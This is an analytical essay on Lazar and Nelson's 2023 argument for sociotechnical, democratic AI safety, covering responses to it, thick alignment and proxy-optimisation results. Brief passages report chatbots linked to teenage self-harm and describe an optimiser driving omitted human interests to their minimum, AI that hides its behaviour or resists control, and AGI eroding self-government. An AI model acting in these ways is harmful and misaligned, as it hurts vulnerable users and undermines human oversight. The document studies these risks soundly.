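# "AI safety on whose terms?": Lazar and Nelson's case for sociotechnical, democratic AI safety

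## What the editorial said and the dispute it entered

"AI safety on whose terms?" is a one-page editorial that the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson published in *Science* in July 2023. Governments and companies were deciding that summer what AI safety would cover and who would get money to work on it. Lazar and Nelson argued that the technical research agenda then called AI safety was inadequate to its task. They held that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people, institutions, incentives and power relations around it, could limit the dangers of artificial intelligence. This account is based on the editorial's abstract, sentences others have quoted from it, and what Lazar, Nelson and others have written about it.

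### The two authors

Lazar came to AI from the ethics of war, the subject of his book *Sparing Civilians* (2015). In 2023 he was a professor at the Australian National University, where he ran the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab. Much of his writing was about the power that companies and states exercise through automated systems. The lab moved with him to Johns Hopkins University in January 2025.

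Nelson is a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton who has written mostly on race, genetics and medicine. From 2021 to 2023 she worked in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, as its first deputy director for science and society and for a time as its acting director. She told Ghaziani (2024), in *Lead with Your Heart*, that the post had previously covered only science and that colleagues in meetings would turn to her as "the society person". In its profile *Alondra Nelson*, the Institute for Advanced Study calls her the architect of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles that the White House issued in 2022. The first principle was "safe and effective systems", and Wang (2024) notes in *Contesting AI Safety* that it covered discrimination and bias, limits on the use of data, and independent audits of AI companies. Nelson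 had therefore put a broad meaning of "safety" into a government document before she and Lazar defended one in *Science*.

### Safety, ethics and "sociotechnical"

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, and the dispute is over how broadly to define it. According to *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), the people who used the phrase for most of the preceding decade were a small group worried about catastrophic and largely theoretical risks. The gravest of these is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the group's technical work goes into alignment, which means making an AI system act as its designers intend or according to human values. AI ethics developed separately. It covers research on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI, and mostly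 concerns systems already in use, such as a lender's scoring model or software that monitors workers.

AI safety and AI ethics differ in their communities as well as their subjects. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) reports on a meeting that Lazar helped organise at Stanford in November 2023 to get the two groups talking. There Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA described AI safety as a community with its own terminology and source texts, and with close ties to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now). It had its own web forums, careers advice, forecasting sites and prize competitions. Much of its research came from AI companies or from nonprofits that effective altruists funded. Ahmed thought AI ethics could learn from how well this worked. Others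 objected that a community whose members had such similar backgrounds could easily shut outsiders out of the conversation. Participants also warned against treating either group as uniform.

"Sociotechnical" is a much older word than either label, and a study of medical advice from chatbots helps show what it means. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, on ten written scenarios in which someone falls ill and has to decide what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. Some could consult one of the models, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. People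 with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher in the group without a chatbot. The chatbots made no measurable difference to how well people chose what to do next.

In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain, but one chatbot recommended emergency care and the other told its user to lie down in a dark room. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, people often failed to pick it out from the wrong ones. The usual tests did not predict these problems. For some scenarios, the models scored above 80% on medical exam questions matched to the scenario, while the people using them scored below 20%.

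These participants were acting out a scenario, and nobody came to harm. The three models are also old by now, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to today's chatbots. But the experiment does establish that testing a model alone can miss how the model and a person will do together. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) retells a well-known case of harm from a model in actual use. An American health-care model selected high-risk patients for extra care, using each patient's past costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because of inequalities in American health care, less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Its developers had been watching for bias and still missed it.

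Better tests are part of the answer to both failures, and designing them is partly technical work. Bean and colleagues recommend systematic trials with real users before any public launch. But the health-care model's flaw came from a fact about American society, and someone had to know that fact before they could think of testing for it. Kroll and colleagues take the general point from safety engineering, which studies plane crashes and reactor accidents, and where it is widely accepted that accidents happen "even when no components have individually failed".

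### Spring and summer 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. By January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, as Hu (2023) reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach that number, and Instagram two and a half years. On 29 March 2023, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and AI researchers signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on systems more advanced than those already available.

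Two months later, the Center for AI Safety released a shorter statement with more prominent signatories. Its single sentence said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The center deliberately kept the statement to one sentence. In a preamble that DW quoted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), it explained that people found the most severe risks hard to bring up, and that it wanted to make this easier. The statement doesn't mention harms from AI systems already in use, but in the press release the center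 called it crucial to address them, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks.

The statement reached governments fast. On 7 June the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that the country would host the first major global summit on AI safety that autumn. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, mentions the experts' warning of the week before in its third paragraph. Sunak had met the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street in May, and the summit was to bring together countries, leading technology companies and researchers. Apart from Sunak, everyone the government quoted in the release was a company executive, one each from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Palantir, Microsoft and Faculty. A press release is limited evidence of who was involved, but this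 one makes it easy to see why someone might ask on whose terms this was happening.

### The argument, step by step

Lazar and Nelson open by noting that technology companies are cutting their "trust and safety" teams, the staff who deal with harms happening now, while saying they are investing in AI safety.

Bove (2023) documented the cuts in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, published on the day of the pause letter. Microsoft had closed its ethics and society team, Twitter its ethical AI team, Meta its Responsible Innovation group, and Amazon the ethical AI unit at its streaming service Twitch. These were mostly AI ethics teams rather than trust and safety teams, but in late May Nieman Lab (2023) relayed a CNBC report that Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Twitter had sharply reduced both kinds. Google told Bove the claims were inaccurate, Microsoft said "hundreds" of its employees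 still worked on AI ethics, and Meta said it had moved most of the affected staff into product groups. The industry had also laid off more than 300,000 workers since the previous year, so some of these teams may have been cut along with other work that did not bring in money. That weakens any suggestion that companies shifted their attention from present harms to future ones, but they were still publicly emphasizing safety while employing fewer people to work on it.

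The editorial then turns to public money, citing the £100 million that Britain had put into a Foundation Model Taskforce. (Foundation models are large AI systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that people can adapt to many uses.) A good part of what looked like a safety budget in July had started out as industrial policy. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, from 24 April, ministers promised work on safety and reliability, but they talked at least as much about growth, competitiveness and getting AI into public services, and they planned to spend the money on infrastructure and procurement. The emphasis shifted towards safety in early summer, when the government appointed the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. In the government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Sunak spoke of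 a duty to children and grandchildren to see that AI develops safely.

Lazar and Nelson next argue that research priorities are being set now, and they plainly were. On 5 July Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay titled *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* (Clark, 2023). The taskforce had a chair and a budget, and Anthropic, one of the companies whose products it would study, was offering suggestions.

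Lazar and Nelson's main charge is that the prevailing technical agenda cannot answer critical questions. Data & Society, an American research institute, puts the editorial first in its reading list *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024). Its summary names two of these questions: what accountability the public needs from the companies that develop AI, and how to govern a technology that may transform society. It adds that Lazar and Nelson want safety work to take in the values of "a diversity of stakeholders", though the emphasis on stakeholders is Data & Society's wording. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, a short notice on his lab's website, Lazar summarizes the editorial as a call to situate the risks of AI as a technical system within the larger systems it is part of.

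Lazar and Nelson conclude that only a sociotechnical approach can limit AI's current and potential dangers. This is a strong claim about what is necessary, but it leaves room for technical work, and Lazar has said explicitly that he wants plenty of it. Valenzuela and Harding record that when he opened the Stanford workshop four months after the editorial, he argued that the best hope lay in combining deep technical work with an equally robust understanding of how technology interacts with incentives and power.

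In the abstract, Lazar and Nelson offer their approach as the way to deal with "current and potential" dangers, which sets the editorial apart from the attacks on existential risk that appeared around the same time. Kroll and colleagues start from a very similar view of safety but reject questions about risk from "hypothetical future inventions" altogether, which the abstract does not do. Lazar and Nelson widen safety to cover more risks without excluding any. In a passage that Albergotti quotes, they argue that companies and others use unchecked digital technology to pursue power and profit in ways that harm human rights, social justice and democracy. They continue: "Making advanced AI safe means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too."

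### Scope, method and authority

The editorial is a single page, which leaves little room for distinctions, and it conflates at least three claims that could each be right or wrong independently of the others.

One concerns scope, or which harms count as matters of safety. The sentence about "those values" is one such claim. Nelson later defended it by telling Albergotti that academic researchers and companies' trust and safety teams had done the founding work on safe algorithms, that they had always understood safety broadly, and that Britain was now trying to narrow it. Albergotti says that people who worked on bias and surveillance saw themselves as belonging to other fields. Both accounts are probably partly right, since the work Nelson has in mind did exist, but mostly under other names, and the phrase "AI safety" had belonged to the smaller group. The question of scope depends on whether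 grouping many harms under one word gets more of them dealt with, rather than on this history.

The claim about method concerns how to study a harm once it counts as a safety problem, and it does not depend on scope. Someone who cares only about extinction could still conclude that the danger comes largely from competition between companies, and that a laboratory full of engineers is the wrong place to study it. Someone else could count bias as a safety problem and treat it purely as a benchmark score to reduce. Evidence can do more to settle this claim than the other two, and the chatbot experiment is a fair example of the relevant kind.

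The title asks who has the authority to say what "safe" means. One argument for giving more people a say has come from technical AI safety. At the Stanford workshop, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT presented a result he had proved with Simon Zhuang. It concerns a person who cares about several independent features of the world and a machine that optimises a proxy including only some of them. Under mild assumptions, the machine will keep improving the included features at the expense of the ones left out, until the outcome is arbitrarily bad by the person's own standards. If each feature is instead what a different person cares about, anyone left out of the proxy ends up worse off than before.

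People in the audience questioned how well this carries over to real systems, since the features people care about are rarely independent and the conclusion may not follow without that assumption. Another gap is that an expert who somehow knew everyone's interests could put them into the objective, as the theorem requires, without asking anybody. The case for giving people a say, beyond counting their interests, has to come from political philosophy, which is Lazar's field.

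## The case for sociotechnical and democratic safety

Lazar had begun making that political case before the editorial appeared. On 30 May 2023, the day the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement about extinction, he published a reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, with Jeremy Howard of the machine-learning group fast.ai and Arvind Narayanan, who studies AI's effects on society. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) accept that recent progress may have raised the chance that a future system wipes out humanity. They doubt that preventing this should be a global priority, because a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and they think other AI risks are much more urgent.

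### Today's harms first

Lazar and colleagues first argue that a "rogue human" with an AI's help will probably be able to do whatever harm a rogue AI might one day do by itself, and much earlier. For example, systems that can help a criminal run a serious cyberattack will probably exist before any system can run one unaided. The argument is about which danger comes first, so even someone who firmly expects rogue AI can accept it.

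They then argue that if the people who signed the statement believe current systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If the signatories don't believe this, they must think runaway AI is some way off and depends on a scientific advance that nobody can yet foresee. Lazar and colleagues think most signatories held this second view, and much of their case rests on this guess about timing.

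Lazar and Nelson say that if there is time, society should spend it on harms it can already reduce, such as growing inequality and the loss of freedom to governments and companies that misuse AI. They also ask why anyone would trust us to handle future AI if we won't do the hard work on the AI we have. This argument assumes that the same institutions can deal with both. That seems right for auditors with legal access to companies, or for courts that can hold a developer liable. It is less obvious when a system hides what it is doing, since enforcing discrimination law gives a regulator little practice in dealing with such systems.

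A year later, Lazar gave a different reason for putting existing systems and their incremental improvements ahead of systems that would need a breakthrough. In the abstract of a talk in Hong Kong, *What, if Anything, Should We Do, Now, About Catastrophic AI Risk?* (Lazar, 2024), he argued that people have to understand a technology before they can reduce its risks at a reasonable cost, and that nobody yet understood systems that did not exist. He said his reason was not that more was at stake with existing systems, so someone can think extinction is the graver danger and still agree with him about where to start. But the argument weakens if the dangerous systems turn out to be much like the present ones.

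In their May 2023 essay, Lazar and colleagues also argued from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from people who use it to accumulate power and wealth. They said the executives who signed the statement were in the best position to do that, and that the rules these executives proposed against rogue AI would strengthen their position further. The essay doesn't explain how, but one way is that a large company can afford an expensive licence that a small competitor or a university cannot. A rule can favour the firms that asked for it and still be a good rule, so the objection is a stronger argument against letting those firms write the rules than against having rules at all.

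Lazar and Nelson want more than public input on how a "god-like" AI should behave. Near the end of the essay, they also ask whether there is "anywhere, a democratic majority for creating such systems at all".

### Thick alignment

In a lecture at Oxford, Nelson called the idea of alignment "much too narrow a response" to the challenges of AI and proposed "thick alignment" instead, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson*.

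She took the adjective from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. A thin description of a culture records what people do, and a thick description also explains what they mean by it. In an example Geertz borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, two boys each quickly close one eye. One has a twitch and the other is winking at a friend, but a camera would record the same movement. Geertz thought an anthropologist had to work inside a village to tell such things apart.

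Thin alignment is the technical work of encoding values in an AI system, work that the Institute for Ethics in AI calls challenging and important. Thick alignment also requires describing how people will use the system, what incentives its makers have, who holds power over whom, and what the system means to the people around it. Nelson says this analysis helps to "constitute" human values as well as reflect them. In her view, society is still negotiating what it wants from AI, so nobody can give engineers a finished list of values to encode.

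Nelson's clearest example is chatbots and self-harm, which she discussed with Caroline Green of Oxford in a podcast interview, *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026). Some young people have become deeply attached to chatbots and gone on to harm or kill themselves. Nelson points out that these chatbots had probably been through some safety testing and were aligned to some degree, but people were using them for therapy and companionship. She thinks this is a very human thing to do and that a thick approach would have anticipated it. In a *Science* column, *An ELSI for AI* (Nelson, 2025), she cited the first known wrongful death lawsuit against OpenAI, in which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine claimed that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide.

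An engineer might reply that this is ordinary alignment done badly, since a company that knows teenagers confide in its chatbot can train and test it for that. It can, but somebody has to find out what the teenagers are doing, and the company has to be willing to hold back the product in the meantime. Nelson blames the race between companies as well as their narrow tests, and better tests won't slow the race. A harder problem for thick alignment is that she gives no criterion for when a company understands a product's setting well enough to release it.

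Nelson's practical proposal, named in the column's title, is an ELSI programme for AI. ELSI stands for "ethical, legal and social implications", which the Human Genome Project set aside significant funding to study in the 1990s. Making Science Public's *Participation at the core* (2025) notes that Nelson wants community engagement to be central to the AI version. In her interview with Green, she gave an example of what the genetics programme had achieved. Years of ethical debate had not stopped a Chinese researcher from editing human genes, but the international community said almost immediately that it was wrong. After a suicide involving a chatbot, by contrast, people are still arguing about whether the chatbot was to blame.

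Even in Nelson's success story, prevention had failed, and the success was quick condemnation. The two cases also differ because nobody doubted who had edited the genes, whereas people disagree about what causes a suicide, and an earlier discussion of values wouldn't settle that. Another difficulty is that genome research was less commercial, as Nelson acknowledges. She doesn't expect American law to force AI companies to take part, and instead appeals to their reputations and their need for public trust if people are to adopt their products.

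### How the AI Bill of Rights was made

The Institute for Ethics in AI regards the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as an example of this thicker approach, because Nelson's team spent about a year consulting people whom AI affects. The team began with a *Wired* article, *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*, in which Nelson and a White House colleague suggested possible rights. These included the right to know when AI influences a decision about one's civil rights, the right to recourse if an algorithm causes harm, and freedom from both AI that nobody has carefully audited and pervasive or discriminatory surveillance.

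The article ended with a White House email address. Nelson told Green that fewer people wrote than the team had expected, though the spam filter had probably caught a lot of messages. The team also held online round tables, led by civil society groups, on subjects such as privacy and health care. Every team member kept two hours free each Tuesday to talk to anyone who wanted to, and they heard from rabbis and high school students as well as companies and academics. They had a draft in a little under a year.

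This was unusually open for the White House science office, which, as Nelson describes it, used to put "eggheads" in a room to answer questions from the West Wing. But the participants chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample of Americans, and officials still wrote the document. It's also hard to tell how much the public's input changed it. Nelson listed some of the final principles for Green: data privacy, safe and effective systems, knowing when AI is behind an important decision, and having some recourse. All four have close counterparts in the *Wired* article. Nelson herself says the document contained nothing that people in AI policy hadn't said before, but she thinks it mattered that the White House was now saying it, and in plain language.

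The Institute for Ethics in AI sees the consultation as based on the principle, from liberal political philosophy, that those who exercise power over others must justify it in terms everyone could reasonably accept. This principle is closer to the question in the editorial's title, but it has the same gap as Hadfield-Menell's argument for inclusion, because an official could work out alone what people could reasonably accept.

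### People left out of the score

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) sets out the model behind that argument. The machine maximises a score that includes only *J* of the *L* features a person wants more of. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. Each feature also has a minimum value.

They prove that if the machine reaches the highest possible score and stays there, every feature omitted from the score ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were still above that value, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature that is in the score. That would increase the score, so the machine could not have already reached the maximum.

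Suppose a company splits ten units of effort evenly between making its service fast and protecting its users' privacy. It then lets a system that is scored only on speed decide the split. Moving one unit from privacy to speed raises the score, and so does every later move, until the system has put all ten units into speed and none into privacy.

If a unit of speed is always worth as much as a unit of privacy, this leaves the total unchanged at 10. The total falls if each extra unit of a feature is worth less than the one before. For example, if the value of each feature is its square root, the total falls from √5 + √5, or about 4.47, to √10 + √0, or about 3.16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use diminishing returns like these, or each extra unit taking more resources to produce, to find conditions under which the loss can be as large as you like, provided that an omitted feature can fall low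 enough.

In the version with several people that Valenzuela and Harding report, suppose one person cares only about speed and another only about privacy. The person who cares about privacy goes from 5 to 0, whatever happens to the total. So the argument for inclusion needs only the short proof and an excluded person who has something to lose, not the claim about unlimited losses.

That is fortunate, because the dramatic claim has problems. In the forthcoming philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth points out that the floors may not be low enough to cause a loss. If the company had started at 2 and 2 and left six units idle, the sum of the square roots would have risen from 2.83 to 3.16, even with privacy at zero. The conditions also exclude any measure of value with a lower limit, though there may well be a limit to how bad things can get.

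Neth suggests a better condition, which is that some omitted feature is above its floor today and no possible world with that feature at its floor is as good as today's. Full optimisation must then leave the world worse than it is today. The 5 and 5 split meets this condition, but the 2 and 2 split doesn't. Neth also compares the features to people bargaining over fixed resources, where the best solution would not leave everyone missing from the score with nothing. These results are about the long run, not how fast the harm arrives.

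As the Stanford audience suspected, the argument can fail if the features are not independent. Suppose the company makes its service faster mainly by collecting less data. Work on speed then also protects privacy, so a system that ignores privacy may still benefit someone who cares about it. Which interests compete in a particular case can't be determined from the theorem, so someone has to investigate.

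Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They put revenue and engagement into the score because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. In the simulation, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls quickly. Knowing how the company makes its money helps explain this choice of score, since the company has a good reason to measure revenue carefully and much less reason to measure well-being.

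One remedy in the paper is to make the machine hold every omitted feature constant, which is difficult without a full list of them. Another is to let people keep changing the score, which works in the model if the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. Neth objects that to choose the right new score, people would need to measure exactly the things they had left out because they were hard to measure. A more modest strategy is to stop when things seem to be getting worse. The people whose interests the score omits would often notice this first. This favours continuing oversight over a single consultation before launch, but it doesn't establish that those people should have any authority.

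### Input and control

Lazar makes the argument about authority directly in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (Lazar and Pascal, 2024), written with Alex Pascal, who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any human cognitive function at least as well as the median person. They ask whether democracies should allow companies to pursue AGI at all, whereas most public debate had been about guardrails for building it. They argue that people in a democracy stand as equals and govern together, so a few companies have no right to make a choice that would transform everybody's life. They cite human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back.

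Lazar and Pascal credit the leading AI companies with inviting public input, but argue that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control". The companies still choose which questions the public can weigh in on. Once investors have put in tens of billions of dollars, Lazar and Pascal expect their interests to win on other questions, such as which data to train on. They want a strong publicly funded counterpart to corporate research, along with deep democratic oversight. The distinction between input and control also applies to Nelson's consultation, though the officials who ran it at least answered to an elected president.

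Lazar and Pascal also argue that a perfectly safe AGI could end self-government even if nobody seizes power. If it is better than most people at every cognitive task, it will probably be better at making and enforcing rules. Workplaces, schools and government agencies will want to give it tasks, then be tempted to let it choose the tasks, and finally to let it set their priorities. Making AGI controllable would not be enough to prevent this, because decades of research on automation suggest that people who only supervise a machine do badly when they suddenly have to step in.

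The demand for permission in advance is the most contestable part. Democracies usually let companies invent things first and regulate them later, and nobody voted on whether to have the internet. Lazar and Pascal answer that AGI could disrupt economies, politics and culture more than any earlier innovation. Their argument therefore gets stronger the more seriously someone takes the predictions of people who worry about existential risk. A sceptic who expects AGI to be fairly ordinary has much less reason to want a special vote. Lazar and Pascal also don't discuss the practical problem that a country that votes no can't stop companies in other countries from building AGI.

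### Where Lazar and Nelson stood by late 2026

Lazar has changed his mind a good deal about how close dangerous systems are. In early 2024 he and Pascal described existing AI as "undoubtedly far from AGI". In April 2025 he defended "anticipatory ethics", working out the ethical problems of a technology early enough to change its design. He restricted it to futures that we can understand reasonably well from today's AI and institutions, but he thought these probably included radically transformative AI. He argued that such AI might arrive within a decade and would probably resemble existing systems in its design. This removes much of the gap between present and future systems on which his Hong Kong talk had relied. He also rejected the distraction claim, that attention to extinction takes attention away from present harms. He said that evidence had to settle whether one cause draws attention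 from another.

By 2026 Lazar was blunter, writing in *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, a slide deck about his lab's work, that AGI "might kill us all" and that nobody should play this down because it sounds like science fiction. He thinks AI that behaves like AGI is very close. He considers preventing extinction through governance "totally feasible" but expects people to bungle it. His lab now also plans to do technical alignment work, training models to act on moral reasons that he thinks they can already analyse as well as a human expert.

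Lazar is still concerned about power, and no longer only the power of companies. He warns that reducing the risks of AGI creates a reason to centralise authority, and that a society might avoid the worst dangers but lose its liberal democratic values. His lab is working on a decentralised economy of AI agents that would advocate for their users. The slides only sketch this idea, and it is not clear how it would deal with a system that could kill everyone, which seems to require the central control he fears. His first big question about governance is still "Ought we build it at all?"

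Nelson's position has changed less. She told Green that the alignment work in AI safety was "quite narrow and technical", and she partly blamed public distrust of AI on people who release a product and then announce that it could make us all extinct. But in 2023 she started the AI Policy and Governance Working Group with colleagues from Google DeepMind and elsewhere in industry, and its members include people who worry about existential risk as well as people who worry about present harms or mostly see AI's possibilities.

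The group has turned to how governments buy AI, because a government has leverage when it buys. Nelson's model is the promise governments made to buy Covid vaccines if companies could develop them. A government buying AI could likewise ask for a public benefit, such as better access to health information. This is more concrete than most of what she says about thick alignment, since an official could write it into a contract.

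In *Field Theory* (2026), published in *Daedalus* in May, Nelson argued that social scientists can find the history in things that look unprecedented, and can put the people most affected by technological change at the centre. Hendrix and Tucker (2026) published her 22 October talk as *The Edge Dialogues with Dr. Alondra Nelson*. She had been reading manifestos from the technology industry for a year and a half, and began with one from Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that Peter Thiel helped to launch. The manifesto is a lament for futures that never arrived, such as a 1958 Ford concept car with a small nuclear reactor, and Nelson read it as attributing their absence to a loss of nerve. She said her own subject was futures and "who gets to build them".

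## How others answered

### Putting extinction first

Within days of the May 2023 essay by Lazar and colleagues, a technologist published a point-by-point reply. He or she was on a sabbatical to study the existential risks of AI and had no past ties to any AI company. The reply is about priorities, so it doesn't address the claim about method that Lazar and Nelson made in their *Science* editorial that July.

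The technologist argued first that extinction is final, whereas people can recover from inequality or a concentration of power, and that this makes those harms categorically less important. Lazar and colleagues could answer that their complaint was mainly about urgency. They could also question whether people would recover. If a government or company used AI to make its power permanent, recovery would be impossible, and that would itself count as an existential risk. This second reply works for only some present harms, though. A biased lending model does real damage, but a court can order the lender to stop using it.

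The technologist argued that the problem is urgent, citing forecasts of AGI from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (within a decade), Geoffrey Hinton (within 20 years) and Sam Altman of OpenAI (before 2050), and added that a very hard problem is urgent even if it is some way off. The better reply accepts these forecasts. If a hard problem is urgent because the work takes so long, then building independent auditors, liability law and inspectors with real powers is urgent too, since that can take decades. Another reply is that agreement among experts means less when they belong to a small, close-knit group. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which a few donors fund most of the non-profit research and training, and in which researchers often live with, date and work alongside one another. Transformer is criticising the field from inside, since it gets most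 of its own money from one of those donors. This second reply no longer helps Lazar much, because he has since come to expect AGI soon.

Lazar and colleagues had also suggested that the statement's signatories would gain from the rules they proposed. The technologist replied that Hinton had given up a prominent job at Google to speak freely, and that Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were now trying to curtail work they had led for decades. The technologist also argued that saying a product might kill everyone is an odd way for a chief executive to sell it. The first point is good evidence that the scientists were sincere, but the essay's complaint was mainly about executives, and sincere people can still write rules that suit them. The second is weaker than it seems, because such warnings can also promote a company. Transformer describes "safety-washing", in which company leaders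 warn of catastrophe, present themselves as the responsible ones and conclude that they must build the technology before someone worse does.

Finally, the essay had said that executives who believed extinction was close should shut down their data centres. The technologist called this a prisoner's dilemma, because each company does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, though everyone would be better off if they all stopped. The technologist argued that if a careful company stopped alone, a less careful one would take the lead, so only governments acting together could solve the problem. This seems right but incomplete. The essay had also said that the companies should hand everything over to governments, and a company that can't safely stop alone can still lobby for a law that stops everyone. The technologist also traced the danger to competition between companies, which supports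 Lazar and Nelson's claim about method.

### Objections to the word "safety"

On 1 November 2023 Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, said governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities. This is very close to what Lazar and Nelson had asked for. Chen (2023) was answering Harris in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* and doesn't mention the editorial, but the objection applies to both. Chen thinks the broad label is clever politics that will shrink the range of remedies. Once discrimination and surveillance become safety problems, the natural response is an audit, a technical standard or a reporting requirement. None of these would do much about the endless surveillance and the decline of workers' power that, in Chen's view, make AI profitable.

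The evidence is a historical parallel from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs and defined their "right to safety" as freedom from "lawless violence". This implied that lawful violence was acceptable. Reformers ended up modernising the police, and on Murakawa's account their work helped fill America's prisons.

One precedent can't establish that the word always has this effect, and Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), from which Kroll and colleagues take their title, is a famous counterexample. When the American car industry was blaming crashes on reckless drivers, Nader used the idea of safety to make carmakers responsible too. Chen could reply that Nader's argument was still about making better cars, and that the worry is about a debate that never gets beyond improving the product. Lazar does go beyond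 that by asking whether anyone should build AGI at all. Chen is also the policy director of Data & Society, which evidently hadn't given up on the word, since it published its reading list on sociotechnical safety the following year.

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Laura Fearnley and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York, discusses the editorial as an example of a word changing its meaning. The paper borrows the idea of concept creep from psychology, where the term describes how words such as "bullying" come to cover new kinds of behaviour and milder ones. Its baseline is safety science, the discipline behind many industrial standards, which defines a safe system as one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. By that measure, Lazar and Nelson expand the concept by including human rights, social justice and democracy.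 Fearnley and Habli count existential risk from AI as an expansion too, so neither side can easily accuse the other of stretching the word.

Fearnley and Habli think the change encourages developers to spell out which harms they have reduced and for whom, but also sets specialists against one another. They don't judge whether it is an improvement. They quote John Tasioulas, director of the Oxford institute where Nelson lectured on thick alignment, who complained that the declaration from Britain's 2023 summit stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The complaint has some force, because a word that covers every value can't be used to describe a conflict between two of them. Wang gives the example of American controls on chip exports to China, which can pass as a safety measure. People then overlook the possibility that worse relations with China will make a catastrophe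 more likely.

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology keeps the word "safety" but thinks AI researchers are applying it to the wrong thing. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had published the week before, and not to Lazar and Nelson's editorial. The report defines an AI system's safety as the property of avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe says this confuses safety with reliability, because a component can be reliable by itself, but safety belongs to the whole system in which it works, including the people.

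Reliability isn't enough for safety, because an accurate facial recognition system can reliably identify the people its owner wants to persecute. It isn't always necessary either. Pilots can fly safely with AI weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, because they get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing ignored the distinction between reliability and safety when it argued to regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker. The subsystem differed in important ways on the new aircraft and pilots never heard about the differences, which led to a series of fatal crashes.

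Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. A model meant for every use has no particular setting, so nobody can work out in advance everything that might go wrong. Dobbe would rather use simpler models for much high-stakes work.

The argument is convincing about what it takes to call a model safe, but less so about what it takes to call one dangerous. A model that will help anybody make a nerve agent is dangerous in almost any setting, and tests on the model alone can reveal that. System safety methods also have limits. At the Stanford workshop, Shalaleh Rismani presented one in which analysts list the losses they want to avoid and then trace which failures of control could cause them. As Valenzuela and Harding report, this assumes that the analysts already know which losses matter and have some control over the system. That is a lot to assume about a chatbot that people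 use for anything, and even more about a machine that resists control.

### Working on both problems

The workshop opened on 16 November 2023, the day after Chen's article appeared. Since Lazar helped to organise it, it was more an attempt to carry out the editorial's programme than an answer to it. Two of the talks covered ways of giving the public a say in practice. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic described a project that asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for a chatbot and suggest their own. Researchers kept the rules that attracted enough agreement, then trained one model on them and another on rules from Anthropic's staff. The two models performed equally well, and the one with the public's rules was slightly less biased on a standard test. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind had held focus groups with people from four marginalised groups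 in the United States, who also arrived at different rules from the developers'.

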